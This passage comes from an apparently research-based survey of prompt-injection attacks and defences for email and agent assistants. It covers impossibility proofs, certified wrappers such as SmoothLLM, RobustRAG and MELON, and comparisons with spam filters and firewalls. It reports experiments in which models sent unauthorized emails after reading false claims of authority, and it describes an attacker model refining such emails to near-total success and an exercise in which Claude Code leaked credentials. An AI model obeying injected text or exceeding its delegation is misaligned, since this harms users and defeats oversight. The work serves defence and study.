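This proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that better verification can remove the ambiguity. If the assistant can look up the approval in a trusted record, it can tell the two situations apart. They expect unresolvable cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

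One kind of error can also be more harmful than the other. An assistant that never approves an unverified refund never makes the dangerous error, and if it passes those requests to the user, the genuine ones are only delayed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails to see how real systems handle such claims. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause. One said that someone had already authorized the assistant to act. The other made a neutral request or said that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contained typical injection phrases.

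The researchers tested whether Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that detect injections, could tell the versions apart. The score was the chance that a classifier rates a random authority-claiming email as more suspicious than a random neutral one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test was hard because they look for injection phrases and are given only the email, from which even a careful person couldn't tell whether the claim was true.

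In the next experiment, two assistants read the emails and could send replies. The user asked either for a reply or only for a summary, in which case the assistant should have sent nothing. One assistant ran on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on SecAlign, a version of the same model that Meta trained to resist injections. The table gives the share of cases in which each assistant sent an email.

| User's request and type of email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign |
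|---|---|---|
| Summary only, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only, email claiming authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed, email claiming authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign did much worse than the model it was based on when the user had asked only for a summary. The false claims of authority explain little of this, since they raised each model's sending rate by only three or four percentage points. Both models sent too readily, and their instructions encouraged this somewhat by telling them to send without asking whenever they judged it appropriate. The experiment is good evidence that training against injections doesn't teach a model the limits of what its user has delegated, but weaker evidence that false context fools models.

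Training against injections also made SecAlign worse at reporting them. Neither model sent anything when given 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier competition. But when the user had asked for a warning about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged only 54.6%.

False context was far more effective when an attacker could refine it. In 150 scenarios where the user had not authorized the assistant to send anything, a model with access to the assistant's instructions wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. With up to 45 tries per scenario, in three series of 15, it succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its first email worked 61.4% of the time. Without further changes, the best emails also worked in 92.6% of cases on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2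 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4, all from other companies.

Despite these numbers, the experiment is not an example of the dilemma in the proof. The user's actual request was in the conversation, correctly labeled, and it didn't authorize sending anything. A model that gave emails no authority, as OpenAI's Model Spec requires by default, would have withheld every reply. That would have been a mistake whenever a user really had given permission elsewhere, which is the kind of error the proof predicts. The models in the experiment instead sent replies without authorization, an error that better training could make less frequent.

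Two more experiments involved no attacker. In 300 scenarios, a user gave an agent a limited job, and a colleague then asked for something outside it. With no earlier exchanges to learn from, the models carried out the colleague's request about a third of the time. After a series of legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

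In another 100 scenarios, one email thread contained both an authorized task and an unauthorized message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorized message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models made no errors. A clear instruction prevented most of the failures, so they came from vague delegation rather than an unavoidable dilemma.

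### Limits of current models and limits of any reader

Role confusion is a weakness of present models. People also go by style, which is why a fraudulent email in the boss's manner can work, but they rarely confuse an instruction they hear from the boss with one they read in a stranger's letter. The theorem of Pant and colleagues likewise concerns systems that process all text through one pipeline, and the result of Wolf and colleagues concerns models that infer how to behave from everything in the prompt. Changes in training or architecture could remove these conditions.

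Parts of the inseparability proof apply beyond language models. The error of ½(1 − TV) applies to anyone who must guess a message's source from evidence that fits both possibilities, such as a clerk reading an unsigned note. An employer who has watched a clerk turn away 100 fraudsters can't be certain the clerk will turn away the next one, just as a developer can't be certain how a model will handle an untested wording.

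Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument applies in full to human readers. A clerk who gets the email about the refund faces the same choice as the assistant. No improvement in separating instructions from data would help either of them, because they can know who wrote a claim without knowing whether it is true. The clerk can phone the head of the department. An agent needs an equivalent check, such as a trusted record or a question to the user, or else a rule about which error to prefer. The rule is easy to choose for forwarding an entire inbox, which the agent can refuse to do by default because users seldom want it and can confirm when they do. But refusing every claim it can't check would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to settle refunds on its own.

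None of these proofs shows that a model with reliable labels must obey a stranger's instructions at any particular rate. David C's view that there is a good chance injection will never be properly fixed is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it is a forecast. A developer could still hope to prove a low limit on how often a model fails, provided the limit covered only obeying instructions from the wrong source, not believing false statements in an email.

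## Could any training method give a certified guarantee?

The impossibility proofs don't rule out a model that obeys the wrong source only very rarely. A certificate, meaning a proof that covers every input in a defined set, could show that a model is this reliable, but no training method has yet produced one for instruction precedence. Several papers present certified or provable defenses against hostile text, but their proofs cover narrower claims, mostly about procedures wrapped around a model.

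### Three kinds of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for at least three kinds of result, which would entitle a deployer to make very different claims.

| Kind of result | What a deployer could say about the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Proof over a defined set of inputs | No email of up to 500 words can make it forward mail against the user's wishes |
| Statistical bound over a sampled distribution | With 95% confidence, fewer than one in 1,000 emails like the sampled ones make it do so |
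| Empirical score | Three of the 1,000 attacks in the test made it do so |

Most results on trained models are empirical scores. For example, *SecPO* (2026) introduces a training method and reports that the best of three adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta's SecAlign. This is a large improvement, but a fourth attack could succeed more often, and the score gives no upper bound on how often.

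A statistical bound, like the upper limits for tests with no successful attack, applies only to cases from the same source as the sample. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) strengthens such bounds for random changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning. A deployer could learn from such a bound how often accidental rewording makes the model fail, but not how often an attacker could make it fail.

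A proof covers the worst input in the set, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model. The guarantee can be a limit on probability, for example that no email has more than a one in 100 million chance of success.

### Why neural-network verification falls short

Engineers can already prove guarantees like this for small neural networks. For example, a verifier can check whether a road-sign classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a certain photo by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel. The verifier calculates the range of values that each unit in the first layer could take across these images, uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network will classify all of these images as stop signs. Training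 can help because a developer can penalize wide ranges, which can make the network easier to verify.

Language models are too large for this. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and the error tends to grow from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Exact methods avoid the error, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of units. A language model also runs once for each token it writes, and its earlier output becomes part of the input.

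Certified guarantees are also harder to get for text than for images, because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed by a tiny amount. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token emails, so a verifier would need a way to check them in groups.

Better algorithms might ease both problems, but engineers would still need a precise statement to prove. "The developer's instruction wins" is not easy to write as a condition on the output, unlike "the network labels this image a stop sign."

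### Attempts to define precedence

For IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues used a rule that narrows the set of acceptable replies level by level. The rule is exact once someone has specified which replies satisfy each instruction. Specifying those replies is easy when the instruction is to use a certain word but hard when it is to be reasonable about refunds.

*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) translates each instruction into a logical constraint on the reply. A solver, a program that finds the best solution to a set of logical constraints, then selects which instructions to keep. It weights each higher-ranked instruction more heavily than all the lower-ranked ones combined, so it drops a lower-ranked instruction if following it would violate a higher-ranked one.

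The solver correctly handles the conflicts in its input, but a neural network decides which instructions conflict. The team also trained small models to imitate the solver's decisions, but these models don't have the solver's guarantee. When instructions conflicted over several turns of conversation, the best version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the right ones in 38.7% of cases, up from 20.3%.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) defines the active instructions as those that no conflicting higher-ranked instruction overrides. Identifying them can require a lot of interpretation. In one of the paper's examples, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. The email is only data if the user wants a summary of new mail, but if the user wants the assistant to answer new mail, it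 carries an implied request that conflicts with the system prompt. The definition therefore relies on a function that extracts the instruction from a message given its context, and nobody has written that function down.

A proof would also have to cover the model's output, not just its reasoning. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's tests, a model's reasoning included the rule against revealing a secret code, but its output then revealed the code in a pseudocode description of its instructions.

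Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, come closest to the kind of limit that a security boundary needs. They first designate certain outputs as bad, such as a call to a tool that the user's policy forbids. They then compare the attacker's text with a harmless text that carries the same permitted information. An agent meets their definition if, for every attacker with feasible computing power,

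|P(bad output given the attacker's text) − P(bad output given the harmless text)| ≤ ε

This covers the worst attacker and allows for a small failure rate ε, but no model has been shown to meet it. Alpay and Alpay tested two models with fewer than two billion parameters, checking only whether certain marker strings appeared in the output. They acknowledge that passing this check doesn't certify the general property, since a model could reveal a secret in other words. A learned hierarchy leaves the hostile text where the model can read it, and they point out that any security argument for such a defense has to bound the model's chance of obeying that text.

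*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs for a related definition, which compares an agent with one whose model never obeys untrusted text. The proofs concern leaks from agents under a separate monitor and do not cover trained behavior.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces certificates without analyzing the inside of the model. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, and Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted it to jailbreaks that add a string of characters to a harmful request. It has three steps:

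1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and check whether each reply is harmful.
3. Take a majority vote and return one of the replies from the winning side.

This works because such strings are often fragile. In tests on two open models, changing 10% of a string's characters could cut the attack success rate below 1%.

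To derive a bound, let α be the chance that the model gives a safe reply to a randomly changed copy. With N copies, the vote comes out safe if at least half the replies are safe, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack string fails if and only if at least k of its characters change. Then α is essentially the probability that random changes alter at least k of the string's characters, which can be calculated by counting the possible positions of the changes.

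In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models. Attack success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero at some point. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore made the weaker assumption that an attack still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes.

In the worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character attack string, and the defense changes 24 of the 240. Measurements on Llama 2 suggested k = 6 for ε = 5%. The probability that at least six changes fall within the attack string is 97.8%, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 92.9%. With ten copies, the formula gives a probability above 99.99% that the vote is safe.

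The proof's strength is that the defender picks the changes at random, so the ten votes are independent by design and the attacker can't predict them, much as an attacker can't predict an encryption key. But ε is an average over the attack strings that the researchers tested. Suppose that 5% of strings survive any change and the rest survive none. The average is still 5%, but the vote stops only 95% of attacks, however many copies it uses. The bound therefore depends on the assumption that the attacker's next string will be as fragile as ε implies.

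### Why paraphrases escape

In its original form, randomized smoothing certifies that all inputs within a set distance of a given input get the same answer. For text, a natural distance is the number of changed characters, but this is a poor measure of meaning. "Forward the inbox to me" and "I need copies of all your mail" make the same request but differ in almost every position, while changing one letter turns "do not forward this" into "do now forward this". A certificate that allowed ten changed characters would cover typing errors but not a reworded instruction. If an attacker writes an email from scratch, there is also no harmless original, so it isn't clear where to measure the distance from.

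SmoothLLM's certificate avoids measuring that distance by assuming that changing a few characters breaks the attack, but this assumption doesn't hold for a plainly worded request. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that persuasive prompts written by another language model survived character changes better than strings found by automated search, because the persuasive prompts depend on meaning for their effect. They left changes of wording to future work.

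*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) changes prompts in ways that preserve their meaning, because changing characters can make ordinary requests unintelligible to the model. Rewording may disrupt a jailbreak that relies on odd phrasing, but if an email contains a request for the inbox, a faithful paraphrase will keep that request.

### Voting among isolated sources

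Another family of certificates assumes the attacker controls a limited number of sources but can write anything in them, so paraphrases are no longer a problem. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. The model reads each passage in a separate run, and the system combines the answers, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only one of those answers.

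Suppose a system answers a multiple-choice question by picking the answer that the most passages support, and one of its ten passages is poisoned. If six clean passages support one answer and three support another, the attacker can narrow the count to six to four at most, so the winning answer stands. RobustRAG certifies an answer when its lead among the clean passages is greater than the number of poisoned ones. In tests on two small open models with one poisoned passage in ten, it certified correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. It could not certify any answers when five of the ten passages were poisoned.

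*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to actions such as payments. Before the model reads any untrusted document, the system uses the user's request to fix the type of action and the eligible sources. The model then reads each document separately and reports details such as the payee.

If n independent sources name the payee and the attacker controls k of them, the true name gets at least n − k votes and a false one gets at most k. The system pays only if exactly one name has at least n − k votes. It can therefore always pay the right person if n − k > k, or

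n > 2k

With five sources, the vote is still correct if two are poisoned, because only the true name can get the required three votes. With four sources, two poisoned ones could force a tie, and the system would have to ask a person. A stricter rule requires every source to agree. The system then never pays the wrong person as long as one source is unpoisoned, but a single poisoned source can block the payment.

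| Independent sources | Poisoned sources tolerated with the right payment still made | Poisoned sources tolerated without a wrong payment, if all must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 |

Pandey and colleagues tested the vote on five recent models, with one of five documents poisoned. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 followed the injection every time, but the voting system never made a wrong payment. The certificate doesn't depend on the model's resistance to injection. It depends on four other assumptions:

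- Attackers can't forge the identity of a source.
- They can't alter certain reference lists, such as the list of approved accounts.
- Each document is reliably tied to one transaction.
- The model reads honest documents correctly.

Independent sources are also scarce. One attacker can falsify a list and the two that copy it, so the three don't count separately. Of 70,966 people and organizations on sanctions lists, at most about 15% had three or more independent issuing authorities.

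Votes of this kind could help with the email that falsely claims a department head approved a refund, if other records show whether the approval exists. They don't help with the instruction to forward the inbox, because it comes from a single email and the assistant must decide whether the sender has any authority, not whether a fact is true.

### What MELON proves

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its defense against indirect injection as provable. MELON runs the agent twice on the same tool results, once with the user's request and once with a neutral task in its place. If both runs make similar tool calls, those calls probably came from an instruction in the tool results, and MELON stops the agent.

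The proof concerns an extended version that repeats the second run with many different neutral tasks and averages the similarity scores. Let μ be the expected score for an attack and θ the threshold for an alarm, with μ above θ. The chance that n scores average less than θ, so that the attack goes unnoticed, is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

For n = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is about 0.03%. But the inequality requires independent scores, and Zhu and colleagues don't argue that repeated runs of one model on the same hostile text are independent. They also assume the value of μ, which an attacker would try to lower. "Provable" therefore describes only the effect of averaging many detectors that are assumed to work already.

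The experiments used one neutral task at a time, not the ensemble in the proof. On GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, an average of 0.24% of attacks succeeded across four standard types. This is a good empirical result, but it is not a certified guarantee.

### Certificates from training and from wrappers

SmoothLLM, RobustRAG, the payment vote and MELON are all wrappers that a deployer can put around an existing model. A better model can make them more useful, for example by answering more questions correctly under RobustRAG. But none requires a model trained on the instruction hierarchy or proves that such a model will follow it.

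*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies instruction following and tool calls, but only against attackers who tamper with the training data. A certified model could still obey hostile instructions in an email it reads.

### What a certificate of precedence would need

A certificate for the email assistant could start from a narrow specification, such as "the assistant forwards mail only when the user has asked it to". This is easier to formalize than "the developer's instruction takes priority", especially if users choose the task from a menu.

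The set of inputs would have to include everything an attacker could realistically write. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines such a set, which contains every version of a document that an attacker can produce by inserting instructions at a marked place.

The set would also need to include long conversations. In a test by Kariyappa and Suh, the system prompt told Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. The model answered in English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight exchanges did. A certificate that covered only short conversations would not have ruled out this failure.

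The bound would have to hold for every text in the set and be low enough for the number of tries an attacker can make.

However, once a developer can state the rule about forwarding this precisely, a short program can usually enforce it by checking each use of the forwarding tool, without any proof about the model. A certificate would add more where a developer can define the right behavior but a program can't check it from a single run. For example, an instruction hidden in one email should not change how the assistant summarizes the others. Checking that would require knowing what the assistant would have written without the instruction.

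## How does trained resistance compare with spam filters, antivirus and firewalls?

Nobody can certify trained resistance against every input, but the same is true of spam filters, antivirus programs and web application firewalls, which organizations have relied on for decades. A defender of learned hierarchies can fairly ask why trained resistance should meet a stricter standard.

### Three older defenses

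A statistical spam filter learns from sorted mail how often each word or other feature occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. In the simplest version, it starts with the overall odds that an email is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each feature it finds:

P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)

A word that occurs in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail quadruples the odds that an email is spam. A spam filter blocks the email if the final odds pass a threshold. It misses malicious emails that have the features of ordinary ones, and lowering the threshold to catch more of them also blocks more legitimate mail.

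Commercial filters, which also use evidence such as the sender's reputation, do very well. In *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) report on eleven products that received 97,781 spam emails over 16 days in May. Nine caught more than 99% of the spam without blocking any of 1,177 legitimate emails (not counting newsletters). The open-source filter Rspamd caught 68% and blocked 3.3% of the legitimate emails. These figures may overstate how well the industry performs, since half of the products tested took part on condition that their results stayed private. The spam that was hardest to catch came through reputable services or apparently hijacked business accounts, so the sender's reputation counted in its favor.

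Antivirus software first compares a file with signatures, patterns taken from known malware. New or disguised malware has no matching signature, so the software also watches what a program does when it runs. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied behavior detectors that caught about 95% of malware in sandboxes (isolated test systems) with a 1% false alarm rate. On records from real users' computers, the same methods caught about 17%, or 49% after the team trained them on such records.

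Part of the gap arose because all the malware in the real-world records had already got past a vendor's other defenses. Adjusting the sandbox test for this lowered the detection rate from 95% to about 60%. A model's score on standard injection attacks could likewise overstate its resistance if it mostly faces attacks that earlier safeguards missed.

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that match rules for known kinds of attack. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) reports that ModSecurity, a widely used firewall, missed 109 of 901 SQL injection attempts, or about 12%, when tested with its default rules. The defaults are meant to limit false alarms, which have been a problem for these rules. *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018) put the false alarm rate at close to 40% in some cases.

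Firewalls are most useful when an application has a flaw that its owner hasn't yet fixed. In late 2025, a researcher found that strangers could run code on servers that used React, a popular toolkit for building websites. React received the report on November 29 and published a fix on December 3 (React, 2025). Cloudflare, which runs a firewall for many websites, had rules against the attack in place a day earlier, on December 2. The hosting company Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way around its firewall and paid $1 million for 20 of them, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. Vercel said this work helped it block more than 6 million attempts to exploit the flaw.

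Even so, React told users not to depend on hosting companies' temporary protections and to update immediately. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) announced an emergency rule for a later flaw and also advised upgrading. Vercel added no firewall rules for another set of flaws in May 2026, because a firewall could not reliably block the attacks. The firewall gives owners time to repair the application, and everyone involved treats the repair as the real defense.

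### Cohen's proof

In 1984, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can identify every virus correctly. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, counts a program as a virus if it infects other programs. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Someone could then write a program that does the following:

1. It runs D on its own code.
2. If D answers "virus", it infects nothing.
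3. If D answers "not a virus", it infects another program.

Whatever D answers about this program is wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist.

Evans (2017) explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some program, but could still be right nearly all the time. Vendors can also choose which errors to risk, since a detector that flags more programs misses fewer viruses but annoys more customers. Kaya and colleagues note that signatures and similar checks are enough to classify most existing files, so antivirus software was worth having despite the impossibility proof.

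Cohen argued that detecting viruses by their behavior is undecidable too. A compiler legitimately modifies other programs, and only its input determines whether it is spreading a virus. But Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that watches a program run and blocks its harmful actions could not be perfect. The difficulty is defining "harmful" precisely enough to stop every malicious action without stopping useful ones. The two positions are compatible because Evans's system needs a definition of forbidden actions but doesn't have to predict what a program will do. For the same reason, a program that blocks an email assistant from forwarding mail doesn't have to recognize prompt injections.

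Cohen's proof doesn't apply directly to a model that reads email, since anyone with a copy of the model can test whether a particular email hijacks it. But like the proof, impossibility arguments about language models often give no failure rate, so they can't show that training is useless.

The history of antivirus doesn't show that training is sufficient either, because antivirus software runs on computers whose operating systems also enforce permissions. Malware that the antivirus misses must still exploit another flaw to read a different user's protected files.

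Cohen also saw that attackers benefit from knowing how a detector works. He wrote that any particular virus can be detected, but that any particular detector can also be evaded, and that an attacker who knows a detection threshold can keep a virus below it. His contradictory program is the extreme case, because it calls the detector before it acts.

### Separate injection detectors

The closest equivalent of these defenses for a language model is a separate classifier that screens text before the model reads it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen such detectors on tool outputs from two simulated agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on a third benchmark, BIPIA, which hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. The table gives results for four of the detectors. For the first three columns, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged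 1% of harmless text. The last column uses the default threshold and counts a task as blocked if the detector flagged any harmless tool output the task needed.

| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | AgentDojo tasks blocked by false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
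| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

PIGuard had the best score on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included more than 1,000 BIPIA inputs, but none contained the attacks used in the test. It also classified a tool's harmless message, "Password updated.", as an attack with complete confidence. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks without training on their attacks, probably because its training data resembled tool output.

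Liu used only attacks from public benchmarks, so the catch rates are the most the detectors could be expected to achieve against an attacker who adapts. Most detectors also missed injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. Liu recommends using the detectors as filters alongside other defenses, not as replacements for them.

OpenAI is more pessimistic about this approach, which it calls "AI firewalling", and says that such systems usually don't catch fully developed social engineering attacks. This is consistent with the near-chance scores of Meta's classifiers on emails with false claims of authority. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) adds that a filter has to be fast, so it is often a smaller model than the one it protects, and an attacker can write an injection that only the larger model can understand. Red Hat compares these filters to web application firewalls and calls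 them "at best a safety net".

### Where the safeguard sits

An injection detector shares most of a web application firewall's strengths and weaknesses. A learned hierarchy differs from both.

| | Spam filter | Antivirus | Web application firewall | Learned hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Between sender and reader | Beside the programs it checks | Between the internet and the application | Inside the model that holds the authority |
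| Update within hours | Yes | Yes, with new signatures | Yes, with new rules | Unlikely, since it takes retraining and testing |
| Record of blocked attacks | Spam folder or log | Quarantine and log | Log | None, unless the model reports them |
| Free testing by attackers | Yes, with their own account | Yes, with their own copy | Often, with their own account | Yes, if the model is public |
| Result of a miss | A bad email reaches the reader | Malware runs with the user's permissions | The attack reaches the application | The model uses its authority for the attacker |
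| Sturdier defense behind it | The reader's judgment and account controls | Operating system permissions | A repaired application | Only what the deployer adds |

Attackers can freely test their attacks against all four defenses, which is a weakness, and publishing a classifier makes this testing easier. David Krueger, a professor at the AI research institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that open classifiers help attackers develop ways around them.

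The difference in speed is easy to exaggerate. React's developers had created a fix two days after the report, so the firewall rules mainly protected websites that hadn't installed the fix. A retrained model, like the one in Atlas, reaches all its users at once. Until the retrained model is released, a deployer can change the model's instructions or add a detector. But only the model's developer can change the trained hierarchy, whereas a website's owner can write a firewall rule.

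The lack of reliable records is a larger problem. ModSecurity's log let researchers identify exactly which attacks it had missed. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to have Claude tell the user about any instructions it finds in retrieved content, but this record depends on the same model recognizing the attack. Anthropic also warns that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

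The most important difference is where the safeguard sits. Spam filters, antivirus programs and firewalls each stand in front of a component that holds authority, such as an office worker or a web server, whereas a learned hierarchy is part of how that component behaves. If a spam filter misses the stranger's email, a person still has to decide whether to send the stranger anything. The attacker doesn't need a second flaw once the email gets past the assistant's training, because the assistant has already decided to comply and has full access to the mailbox.

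A miss by one of the older defenses can be just as damaging. Someone who got past the firewall of an unpatched React site could run code on its server. But once the owner installed the patch, the same request would do no harm even if the firewall let it through. No comparable patch exists for a model's tendency to obey the wrong text, so if a detector in front of the model misses an attack, only another fallible safeguard remains. Hierarchy training is therefore more like training employees to recognize scams, the comparison Red Hat makes, than like any filter.

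### Judgment in context

The same position gives the model an advantage over a filter. An email that asks an assistant to send a contract to an outside lawyer could be an attack or a message the user is waiting for. A filter that sees only the email can't distinguish these cases. The model's context may include what the user asked for, who the lawyer is and what the user and the lawyer have already discussed.

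Anthropic's guidance illustrates the problem. It recommends using a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to screen tool output before the main Claude model reads it. The small model has to judge whether the content is meant to cause actions that the user did not request, but the sample prompt doesn't include the user's request. The guidance also advises developers to tell the main model where each piece of content came from, because this helps it judge how far to trust any instructions inside.

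Some evidence suggests that training now stops more attacks than filtering does. With auto mode and other safeguards off, Anthropic's latest models obeyed 0.09% of the attacks in the Trajectory Labs test, while the best detector in Liu's study missed 17.8% of the attacks on AgentDojo. The two tests used different attacks, so we can't tell from these figures how large the advantage is.

However, context alone doesn't explain it. Liu also gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool output and asked them to identify injections. The models caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, less than the best dedicated detectors did. These were small, older models using a single prompt, and a stronger model might do much better. But a filter as capable as the main model would slow every request and cost more, as Red Hat points out, and it might be vulnerable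 to the same attacks.

Even if a separate filter has worse judgment than the main model, it has the advantage of no access to the mailbox, so an email that fools it can produce only a wrong verdict. The main model needs both the context and the authority to act on the mailbox, so an email that fools it can also lead it to misuse that authority.

An attacker can corrupt the context itself. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. The instructions came from the user, so they had a user's authority under the hierarchy, and Anthropic says its classifiers had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic expects a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Only limits on which files the agent could read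 and where it could send data would have stopped the theft.

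## What does a learned hierarchy add to a layered defense?

Limits on file and network access can stop a theft like the one in Anthropic's exercise, but some injections cause harm using only actions that those limits allow. The model's own resistance is the main protection against these injections and the first of several layers against most others.

### Harm inside permitted actions

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta et al., 2026) describes a product review that contains an instruction to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. If a shopping assistant obeys, the user gets a false summary. A program that checks the assistant's tool calls finds nothing to block, because the assistant has only done its job of reading and summarizing reviews. Likewise, an email assistant with permission to answer customers could follow a stranger's instruction to tell one of them that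 the refund deadline has passed, and the program would find nothing wrong with the tool or the recipient.

An outside rule against misleading replies would need a definition of "misleading" that a program can apply. Even *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues for treating the model as untrusted, acknowledges that formal policy languages cannot express context-dependent terms such as "sensitive" and "harmful." A second model could compare the summary with the reviews, but that would be another learned safeguard. Hierarchy training helps only against instructions, so it does not help when a fake review simply lies about the product.

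Injection training can also reduce quality, because a model may learn to discard text it should keep. A translator, for example, should translate a hostile instruction in a review, not omit it. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, defenses and reasoning settings, and none scored high on both security (not obeying planted text) and fidelity (not ignoring it). Two Llama models with Meta's SecAlign training reached 99.3% security but only 71.0% and 73.9% fidelity. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) found that injection training lowered small open models' completion rates on agent tasks by 1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and method. Some of this loss is avoidable. Further training of one SecAlign model cut omissions on an unfamiliar editing task from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still obeyed fewer than 1% of the injections. *RAISED* (2026) reports that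 training a model on its own outputs, called self-distillation, leaves its answers to harmless questions largely unchanged.

The right balance depends on the job. Let α be the probability that a suspicious sentence is an attack, C₁ the cost of obeying an attack, and C₂ the cost of dropping a harmless sentence. Dropping the sentence is the cheaper choice when

α > C₂/(C₁ + C₂)

If a hijack does 99 times as much harm as an omission, the model should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translator, an omission may do more harm than a hijack.

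### Most attacks stop at the model

Safety training stops most of the attacks that OpenAI has seen against ChatGPT, although the true share may be lower because successful attacks can go unnoticed. Tests suggest that the share also depends heavily on the attacker. In a browser test that Anthropic published in September 2026, about 97% of single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 failed without any added safeguard. In a coding test with a much stronger automated attacker, more than half succeeded.

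Stopping attacks at the model leaves fewer for the later layers to handle. Safe Url, OpenAI's check on information that ChatGPT is about to send out, sometimes asks the user for confirmation. If every attack succeeded against the model, users would see far more of these requests and might stop reading them.

Training is also often the only safeguard in every product built on a model. OpenAI uses Safe Url for links that ChatGPT opens in the Atlas browser and in Deep Research, its research agent. But for ChatGPT features that let the agent build small applications, it had to use a sandbox that detects unexpected communications. Engineers have to find the ways data can leave each new product, whereas the model's trained resistance to prompt injection is present even in a product whose developer added no protection. The amount of resistance varies with the setting, as it did for Opus 4.6.

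### How layers combine

Suppose that 2% of attacks beat the model and that a separate guard misses 5% of those. The share that gets through both is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If the guard instead misses 60% of the attacks that beat the model, 1.2% get through. The guard's published miss rate could be 5% in both cases, because testers usually measure it over all attacks, including the many that the model would have stopped anyway. A deployer needs to know how often the guard misses the attacks that the model doesn't stop.

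Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that see the same input. If p₁ and p₂ are their separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

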